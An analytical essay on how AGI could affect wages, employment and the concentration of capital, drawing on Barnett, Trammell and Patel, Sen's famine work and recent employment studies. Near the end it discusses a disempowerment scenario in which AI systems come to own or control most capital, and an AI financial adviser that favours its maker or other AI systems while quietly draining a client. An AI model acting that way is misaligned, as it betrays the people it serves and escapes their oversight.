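England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark's explanation that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

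According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of US horses had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. A 70 percent fall from a peak of about 26 million would leave nearly 8 million horses in 1950, so Bostrom's figure of 2 million for the early 1950s looks too low.

Earlier machines had increased the demand for horses. A horse towing a canal boat could move fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, and cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one ran by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

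In 1900, past experience supported optimism about the demand for horses. So did the standard economic argument that cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on other things, which creates new work. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* observes that this argument applies as well to horses and their oats as to workers and their wages. Unlike earlier technologies, the combustion engine could eventually do almost everything a horse did. The change was slow, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

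Tractors replaced horses on farms even though horses had a comparative advantage in some work. Suppose that in a day a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles of freight, while a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 ton-miles. If that haulage earns less than the horse's keep for the day, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the costs of stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time probably did not fall in the same way.

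An employer compares what a worker adds with what the worker costs, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that the worker will add more. Machines have long created new work for people, but that is weak evidence about what will happen when machines can do the new work too.

People also differ greatly from horses. A horse's owner decided whether to feed and breed it. People make those decisions for themselves, and they can own property, vote and buy things. Property can support someone who earns no wage, and voters can tax the owners of machines or reserve certain jobs for humans. Spending can raise wages directly, but only if it goes to things people make. Tabarrok notes that the income from mechanised farming and transport mostly went to goods and services that horses could not provide.

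Horse numbers later recovered. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, described fifty years of growth, to about ten million animals. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* cites a lower figure, 6.7 million, from a 2023 survey. Most of the jobs horses still do, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse rather than a machine.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

People may have many more jobs of this kind than horses do. If a customer wants a human singer, a machine that sings equally well is not a substitute, so the wage ceiling does not apply. Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the human is part of what the customer is paying for. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, and says these fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

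His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. He also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21 percent to one made by AI. The experiment shows that buyers find human work more exclusive, but not how much more they would pay for a human nurse. Much of the work in those 50 million jobs is also paperwork or routine that customers may be happy to leave to machines.

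Imas expects demand for human service to grow with income. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because people bought other things once food was cheap. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. He claims that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it must rise.

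Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. In his example, a person's satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine goods can contribute up to 10 points and human services at most 1, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and only machine goods become plentiful. With one unit of human services per person, labour's share of spending rises from about 9 percent with one unit of machine goods to about 52 percent with five and 99 percent with ten.

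Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero, because machines will also produce new kinds of goods. In the discussion with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict what people would buy once machines became common. The Mongolian might expect everyone to have enough transport, yogurt and yurts, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of other things to buy. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 percent of national output, and its wages account for less than 0.6 percent.

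Imas objected that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. A doctor fills in forms, calls pharmacies and talks to patients, and if machines did everything except the talking, patients might still pay extra for a human to deliver a diagnosis. He acknowledged that the argument works only if replacing the person lowers the value of the service in enough jobs. Economists do not yet have the data to tell, he said. They would need to measure how much less customers would pay for a service if a machine took over a particular task.

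Customers also have limited time, which may matter more than their budgets, because an hour spent with a human therapist or at a play can't be spent on something else. Trammell points out that most people would not go back to travelling on slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free. If machine-made experiences become good enough, customers may turn down human alternatives at any price. Restrepo similarly imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human.

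## How wages could fall below the cost of living

Trade with machines may leave people with something to sell, but at a price too low to live on. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett explained how this could happen in a growing economy with competitive markets, without anyone cheating or robbing workers. He started from a standard production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

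Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K (factories, roads and other equipment) and a resource W, such as land, that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c are positive, add up to 1 and measure how much each input contributes. If a is 0.6, 1 percent more labour adds about 0.6 percent to output.

The wage equals the marginal product of labour, which for this formula is:

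wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour means a lower wage if nothing else changes. An AGI can by definition do any job a person can, so Barnett adds AGIs to L.

### A hundred times as many workers

Suppose that a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and that AGIs multiply the workforce by a hundred while technology stays the same.

| What grows a hundredfold | Output | Wage |
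|---|---|---|
| Labour | 16 times as high | falls 84% |
| Labour and capital | 63 times as high | falls 37% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100 times as high | unchanged |

If only labour grows, a hundred workers share the tools one worker used before, and each adds much less to output. If capital grows too, each worker has as many tools as before but only a hundredth as much land. The last row matches a thought experiment in Barnett's essay, in which an exact copy of the Earth appears and output doubles. In reality, land can't be copied, so its scarcity eventually holds wages back.

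Better technology can offset the fall in wages. When labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, A has to rise by about 58 percent to restore the old wage. If labour grows alone, A has to rise more than sixfold. The speed of the change also matters, because a 58 percent rise works out to less than 1 percent a year over fifty years but almost 5 percent a year over ten.

Barnett thinks the supply of labour could grow faster than capital for a while, because computing hardware is easier to expand than most equipment. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. But AGIs would also build infrastructure and do research, so he thinks wages could plausibly hold steady or rise for many years.

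His long-run pessimism rests on physical limits to innovation. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow at some point, and after that, adding labour and capital lowers the wage. This is a good argument that technology can't protect wages forever, but the fall could be a very long way off. Faster progress would keep wages up in the meantime but reach the limits sooner. At 30 percent a year, productivity would grow by the same factor in about 1,100 years.

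### The wage floor

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers starve, labour becomes scarcer, and wages rise again.

If AGIs can do the same work, the floor becomes the cost of running an AGI. Suppose a machine costs £5 a day to run and a person needs £20 a day to live. Owners have a reason to add machines as long as a day's work brings in more than £5. At a wage of £10, people can no longer live on their pay, but the number of machines is still growing. Deaths among human workers would not push the wage back up, because more machines would fill the gap. (The same running cost puts a ceiling on what employers will pay a person for work a machine can do.)

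Barnett expects the lower limit on wages to depend on how much energy AGIs need. He argues that AGIs could produce more per unit of energy than people, even on hardware no more efficient than the human body, because people get tired, forget things and lose concentration.

He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal judgements, and he did not calculate them from the formula. They allow for things that might keep wages up, including laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to hire people, and reluctance to let AGIs make management decisions.

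The estimates also concern wages, not welfare. People could live comfortably on dividends, government support and charity. Barnett describes himself as broadly optimistic, but he does not rule out that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, which would make low wages much more dangerous.

### Rent and the price of food

The formula treats all output as one good, so it can't show what happens to food in particular. But it does determine how much land a wage can rent. The rent on land equals the marginal product of land, and dividing the wage by the rent gives:

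wage / rent = (a / c) · (W / L)

Better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so the technology term A cancels out of this ratio. With a hundred times as many workers, a year's pay rents a hundredth as much land, however advanced technology becomes.

Suppose the land needed to feed one person for a year now costs 2 percent of a year's wages to rent. After the hundredfold increase, it would cost 200 percent. Yields per hectare would have to double just for the wage to cover the rent, leaving nothing for seed, housing or heating. General technical progress would not be enough for a worker without land unless it improved farming. A household that owned its plot could feed itself or collect a much higher rent.

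Barnett's own example of a scarcity economy spans the solar system. The resources in land can generally go into either growing food or running computers, so a large enough population of AGIs could bid up land prices until a person's work no longer paid for enough food.

This would require a far larger machine economy than that of 2026. Data centres can also be built where crops don't grow, such as in deserts, so they might not compete much with farms until the less useful land ran out.

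### Malthus, Sen and the Bengal famine

Thomas Malthus gave the classic account of wages and land in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). When wages are above subsistence, the population grows. The additional workers farm the same land, each adds less to the harvest, and wages fall back to subsistence. Barnett notes that scarce land kept most people in extreme poverty for thousands of years, until innovation outpaced population growth after the Industrial Revolution.

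A population of AGIs could grow as Malthus described, but much faster. In his account, people go hungry because there is too little food per person. AGIs don't eat, so harvests could stay as large as ever while people lost the income to buy food.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that famines can happen when people's work or goods no longer buy enough food, even if plenty is available. He used the term "entitlement" for the food a person can legally obtain by growing it, buying it with their earnings or receiving it from others.

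Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 1.5 million people according to the official inquiry and about 3 million by his estimate. He calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees per maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. A labourer whose wage had not changed could buy little more than a third as much rice as before. Wartime spending had raised incomes in and around Calcutta, and many of the city's workers received subsidised rice. Farm labourers and fishermen in the countryside had to compete with these buyers. Peasants and sharecroppers, who had rice of their own, generally fared better.

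Later critics disputed the harvest figures. Peter Bowbrick (1986) objected that Sen had relied on poor statistics and missed a serious shortage. Mark Tauger (2003) argued that a fungal disease had destroyed much of the late 1942 rice harvest and that the official estimates did not reflect the loss. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda also concluded that the shortage was real, and blamed the authorities for putting the war effort ahead of relief.

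If the critics are right, Bengal is a poor example of famine without a shortage. But Sen's account of who went hungry could still be correct even if the harvest was smaller than he estimated, because a shortage does not by itself determine who starves. People who depended on selling their labour were at high risk of hunger when other buyers' incomes rose and drove up the price of food.

Like Calcutta's wartime buyers, the owners of AGIs could drive up the price of rice. They could do this without eating more rice themselves, by outbidding farmers for land. The price would probably rise more slowly than in Bengal, where it nearly tripled in eight months, which would leave more time for relief.

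### Whether technology would outrun scarcity

Barnett's conclusion holds only if machines replace people almost perfectly and a fixed resource is important enough to hold back the whole economy. Trammell, who has worked through similar equations, largely agrees about these conditions. But he thinks fixed resources have only a weak effect at present, because a small share of income goes to natural resources. If c were 0.03 instead of 0.1, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital would cut the wage by only 13 percent. Barnett replied that the conditions are plausible in the long run.

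Land's share of income might not stay small. The formula keeps that share constant, but if producers can't find substitutes for land, it will rise as land becomes scarcer.

If production doesn't depend on a resource in fixed supply, even a robot that can do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity need not lower wages across the economy. Trammell argues that a kilowatt-hour would then produce a lot of valuable goods, so the owners of power plants would become rich, but the worker's output would be worth as much as before. If total output is just machine output plus human output, each person adds the same amount however many machines there are.

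Automation can raise average wages while lowering pay in some occupations. If robots could do only translation, for example, translations would become cheap and translators' pay would fall. Other workers whose skills machines replace completely could lose in the same way.

Machines raise wages if they complement human work even slightly, as in this formula:

Y = (√K + √L)²

If capital grows from one unit to a hundred while labour stays at one unit, output rises from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11. Labour's share of income drops from 50 to 9 percent, but workers earn more than five times as much.

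Owners can put their capital into full automation instead of tools for workers. In one simple model of this choice, when machines working alone become twice as productive, owners withdraw three quarters of the equipment people use and the wage halves, even if land is not scarce.

If nobody earned a wage, people who own machines, land or shares would still have money to spend, and firms could produce what those owners wanted. This is a reply to another objection to Barnett's essay, that firms would have no customers without wage-earners. An economy with few wage-earners would lose many of its present customers, but total demand would not necessarily fall.

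### What models from 2026 add

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, because a smaller share can be worth more if output grows enough. From American data for 1954 to 2019, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American wage growth in that period to the falling share, and estimate that lower labour shares would also raise wages in eleven other rich countries.

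This result is somewhat reassuring about the next steps in automation, but much less so about AGI. It assumes that doubling labour and capital doubles output (constant returns to scale), which leaves out the shortage of land in Barnett's argument. In the same model, the wage is zero when labour's share is zero, so enough automation must lower wages.

The estimate also depends on the units chosen, because it uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is a different number in dollars than in thousands of dollars. If the labour share falls because companies gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

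In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital that replaces people in some tasks and makes them more productive overall. Better AI raises wages in this model unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold, which Yango puts well above standard empirical estimates. But those estimates come from machines that could do only part of what workers do. A machine that can do every job would, almost by definition, be much easier to substitute for a person, so they are weak evidence about AGI.

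Some work might still need people even when machines do nearly everything else. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats each job as a bundle of core tasks. A person keeps the job as long as at least one of them requires a human.

Suppose every job consists of five tasks and machines take over tasks in random order. When machines can do 90 percent of all tasks, 41 percent of jobs still need a person. At 99 percent, only 5 percent do. Most of the jobs disappear late in the process, so a long period of mild effects would not be good evidence that jobs are safe.

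In their model, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Rising pay among those still employed could therefore hide a large fall in what workers earn as a group. But labour income can remain substantial as automation nears completion if AI makes people productive enough in the tasks they keep.

Edhan and Hellman also ask who would pay for the machines. At first, part of the investment comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts labour income too quickly can undermine its own funding. Later, the income from machines may be enough to pay for more machines. They call this point "automation breakaway", after which falling wages no longer slow automation by reducing savings. It could arrive even while automation was reducing total output, if enough income shifted from workers to the owners of machines.

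These models differ mostly in their assumptions about quantities that nobody has yet measured for AGI, especially how easily it could replace people and how fast the tools people use would improve. Barnett's argument correctly describes what would happen under his assumptions, but it offers much less support for his dates.

### Effects on employment so far

Employment data can show whether AI has begun to replace workers and which workers it affects first, but they can't directly test predictions about AGI because no machine could do every job in 2026.

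In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do, then divided them into five groups.

The researchers found no widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. It grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

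Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

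The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Increases in departures and job losses contributed much less. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more to help with their own work. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, suggests that AI applies textbook knowledge well but is less able to replace what people learn through practice, which would explain why beginners lost ground first.

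There are several reasons to be careful about blaming AI for the gap. It shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the ADP sample has too many large firms and workers in exposed occupations to represent the whole country. But the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

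French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts were ending as well. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

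In the French press, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs and noted that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

Canadian evidence gives less reason to suspect AI of reducing employment. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not occupations were exposed to AI. According to MoneySense, a later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring.

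The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble than in 2019 getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers lost or left jobs at about the same rate in exposed and less exposed occupations. But some of the difficulty in getting jobs may have begun before generative AI became widely available.

Hiring weakened first in all three countries. This fits gradual substitution, but it also fits an ordinary slowdown, since firms usually find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people. Barnett's argument concerns pay more than hiring, and in the American records base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has changed little so far. Employers there have adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people.

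## Who owns the machines, and how ownership concentrates

If machines took over most paid work, a household's income would depend mainly on what it owned. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that ownership tends to concentrate over generations because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. In his account, only a shock such as a major war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world where machines can replace workers.

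### Why more machines have raised wages so far

A person has only two hands, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two. When machines need workers in this way, the two are complements, and piling up machines makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. Suppose output per worker is

400 · K / (K + 1)

where K is the number of machines per worker. Compare this with an economy where machines are substitutes for workers, and each machine or worker produces 100 alone. If wages and returns equal marginal products, the two economies develop very differently as machines accumulate.

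| | 1 machine per worker | 3 machines | 9 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need workers: wage | 100 | 225 | 324 |
| Owners' income per worker | 100 | 75 | 36 |
| Income from each machine | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Machines replace workers: wage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owners' income per worker | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Income from each machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first economy, multiplying the number of machines by nine more than triples the wage and cuts the owners' total income by almost two thirds. An owner still gains by adding one more machine, but most of the resulting loss falls on other owners. Trammell and Patel compare this to oasis owners digging wells in a desert. If every owner digs more wells, water eventually becomes so cheap that the owners earn less in total, and everyone who drinks it benefits.

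In the second economy, the owners have nine times as many machines, so they earn nine times as much. The wage stays at 100, but workers' share of income falls from half to a tenth.

The evidence that the past resembled the first economy is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. But these findings, like the estimates Yango relied on, come from a time when machines still needed people.

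Trammell and Patel's argument holds even if machines don't take every job, as long as every human product has a machine-made alternative that buyers find fairly close. Imas disagrees on this point and expects people to keep spending a lot on human service.

### Who would receive the income

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from assets and everyone held the same mix of them, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

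In practice, people hold very different assets. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 percent. That implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9 for shareholdings. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is an unusually poor asset to hold when automation arrives. It doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and very rich people won't compete to buy it. Most of its price reflects the building, which wears out, and the convenience of living near other people, which matters less if nobody commutes to a job. The land itself may be worth little. The median American house costs about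 $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

This part of the argument depends on land staying plentiful. If machines eventually compete for land, as in Barnett's account of falling wages, even a modest plot could become valuable. A house also saves its owner rent, whatever its market price.

The fastest-growing companies may be closed to ordinary savers. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise largely to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can afford to examine a secretive start-up before buying a stake, while a small saver usually has to wait until it goes public, when much of its growth may be over.

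### How differences in saving and returns compound

Suppose two people each own assets worth 100 and have no wages. One earns 10 percent a year and saves 90 percent of it, so her wealth grows by 9 percent a year. The other earns 8 percent and saves half, so his grows by 4 percent.

wealth after 50 years = 100 × 1.09⁵⁰ ≈ 7,436 for her, and 100 × 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 711 for him

She is now about ten times as rich as he is, mostly because she saved more. If both had earned 10 percent, she would still be 6.5 times as rich, but if both had saved half, she would be only 1.6 times as rich. To build that lead, she spends less than he does for about thirty years, starting at 1 a year while he spends 4.

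His wealth has grown too, to seven times what it was. If returns were five times as high, as they might be in an economy of self-replicating machines, the tenfold gap would open in about twelve years.

How people invest also affects who ends up owning the most. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year. Someone who keeps everything in it has no long-run growth, because the doublings and halvings cancel out. Someone who holds half in cash and rebalances every year gains 50 percent in good years and loses 25 percent in bad ones, for long-run growth of about 6 percent a year. Half is the best fraction here under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing long-run growth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given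 enough time.

Wages currently slow the concentration of ownership. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled households whose returns on wealth differ persistently. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63 instead of climbing towards 1, partly because wage earners kept buying shares with their savings and partly because new adults with little wealth replaced people who died. If wages became negligible, workers could no longer buy shares this way, and a family that had spent its fortune could not rebuild it by working.

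Large families can also break up fortunes. If a rich woman has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), but doubts that such splitting would change much, because some rich people would keep their fortunes whole. Trammell and Patel expect trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital to become more common.

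### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers and few machines, so an imported machine adds a lot to output. In the table's first economy, a machine earns 100 where there is one per worker and 4 where there are nine per worker. Investors gain by sending machines to the poorer country, and wages there rise.

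In the second economy a machine earns 100 anywhere, so a large workforce no longer attracts investment. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Countries with valuable resources might still gain, as the Gulf states have by using their energy wealth to attract data centres. But only about 5 percent of world income goes to the owners of natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

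Rich countries could fall behind too if they had to rent their AI from abroad. Wossnig simulated a country like Britain paying licence fees to a foreign AI owner. With fees at about an eighth of output, foreigners came to own roughly 70 percent of the country's capital. When fees rose as automation spread, they came to own almost all of it. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and Wossnig does not present them as forecasts, but they show how a country could automate successfully and still lose most of its capital to foreign owners.

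### Whether capital's share would approach 100 percent

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 percent. That would require machines to substitute perfectly for people, or owners to accumulate machines forever. Owners will add machines only while a machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting to spend their money.

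Rapid progress makes this harder, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a machine has to earn 33 percent of its price each year. If additional machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent. Albrecht adds that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as production needs them, because owners would invest less.

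This is a good objection to the most extreme prediction, but inequality could still reach unprecedented levels. Suppose capital's share of income stopped rising at 80 percent, the Gini coefficient was 0.4 for wages and 0.75 for capital income, and the best-paid people were also the richest owners. The Gini coefficient for total income would be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.68, above South Africa's record.

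### What the argument takes for granted

Other critics, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, think the argument is valid but describes a world that is unlikely to exist. To reach Trammell and Patel's conclusion, one has to assume that:

- humanity survives and people remain the main owners of capital;
- they can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems are far more capable than they are;
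- courts keep enforcing property claims, however large those become;
- for taxes to be a possible remedy, a government under human control can still collect them.

Trammell and Patel say that they only want to explore what follows if Piketty's model holds and AI brings capital-driven growth. This fairly answers the charge of bad logic, but it doesn't make the assumptions likely. Someone who doubts that people would keep control of AI has little reason to worry first about which people own the most.

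Even if property rights hold, today's fortunes may not last. When machines can supply any amount of labour, the most valuable assets will be whatever is still scarce, and nobody knows yet what that will be. Energy sites, permits or some material few people now think about could become more valuable than software companies. Alexander notes that the computing revolution didn't enrich IBM as much as might have been expected, and that chip designs may lose their value once a superintelligence can produce better ones. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that most of the profits from a new technology usually go to the owners of things that complement it. Railways, for example, enriched people who shipped goods more than the owners of the tracks.

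New bottlenecks could therefore ruin some rich families, but they would not necessarily spread wealth more evenly. The owners of whatever became scarce would get rich instead, and there might be just as few of them. People with no assets would gain nothing from the change.

### Whether small holdings would be enough

If the economy grew fast enough, even a tiny share of it might support a family. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander joked that the worst outcome for readers afraid of missing out would be owning a moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. In his earlier essay, Alexander imagined someone with a basic income of $50,000 who invests half of it in a year when investments return a thousandfold. That person starts the next year with $25 million.

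The thousandfold return is an invented figure, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast the economy grows. Suppose a household owns $1,000 of shares that pay $20 a year, and dividends grow in line with the economy. For the household to receive $20,000 a year at today's prices, the economy would have to grow a thousandfold. That would take ten years if output doubled every year, but more than 230 years at 3 percent growth. In the meantime, the household would need another source of income.

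People who own nothing would still depend on gifts or transfers, as in Bostrom's scenario, and Amodei's pledge is only one person's promise.

### Whether people would keep their assets

So far the owners have all been human, but in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that AI systems would end up owning most capital and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. He cited Beren's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which compares people with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled most of the capital and much of politics, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

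Beren thinks the landowners failed largely because factories replaced land as the important kind of capital. They could have sold land and invested in industry, but they would have had to identify the right firms, many of which were new and needed little outside money. An index fund doesn't solve this problem, because it mostly buys companies that are already large.

Even a small loss of share in each round of growth adds up. Suppose that in each round, existing owners capture 99 percent of the new wealth, AI systems get the rest, and the new wealth far exceeds what existed before. If every owner's wealth grows at the same rate, the original owners' share is multiplied by 0.99 each round and falls below half after 69 rounds. If existing owners capture only half of the new wealth each round, the original owners' share falls to about 6 percent after four rounds. Beren estimates that existing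 owners today probably capture less than half.

The historical comparison supports part of this argument by showing that owners of old capital can lose their lead without being robbed, although some of the essay's readers pointed out that many nobles' heirs are still rich. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people, so humanity's share of wealth didn't change. For that share to fall, AI systems would have to own assets themselves or control them for their own purposes. The law does not currently recognise AI systems as owners, so a forecast that they will hold nearly everything is conjecture about future law as well as technology.

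Even if the law never changed, a person could legally own a factory but have little say over what it does. Shareholders already know less about a company than its managers do, and Beren expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster and coordinate better than the owners. One reader replied that people would probably keep most of their capital if AI systems were reliably loyal, as if the aristocrats' share of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making the aristocrats richer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make AI systems loyal.

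Alexander describes an argument that if everyone had equally good AI financial advisers, everyone would earn the same return and the distribution of wealth would freeze. But Trammell and Patel expect people with larger budgets to buy better advice. Neither outcome would reduce humanity's total share of wealth as long as the advisers served their clients. An adviser that favoured its maker or other AI systems could gradually reduce the wealth of a client who couldn't check its work.

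Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some direct evidence about unequal bargaining. In the study, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

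People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

The experiment was small, and its agents traded household goods among volunteers from one company. It supports the claim that a better bargainer can take more without the other side feeling cheated, but it doesn't show that people would lose their savings this way. Bargaining skill matters most when two parties negotiate a price in private. A poor negotiator pays the same supermarket price as a good one, and someone who holds an index fund for decades gives a cleverer trader few chances to exploit them. The risk is greater for people who have to sell a house, a plot of land or a small business, which have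 no standard price.

Beren expects most people to end up much like the investing families in Hanson's 1994 essay, living better than now while their share of the economy shrinks over decades or centuries.

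## Whether falling behind is a harm when living standards rise

The people in Beren's forecast are at a relative disadvantage but not an absolute one, and it is not obvious that this harms them.

### How far labour's share can fall before workers lose

In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three paths for the American economy up to 2030. In the extreme one, AI affects roughly half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025. (These are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62 percent of employees.) Output ends up 32.4 percent higher than without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. If output without AI is 100, the rounded figures for 2030 are:

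| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 132 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 73 |
| Income of all workers | 60 | 60 |
| Cognitive workers | 37 | 26 |
| Other workers | 23 | 34 |

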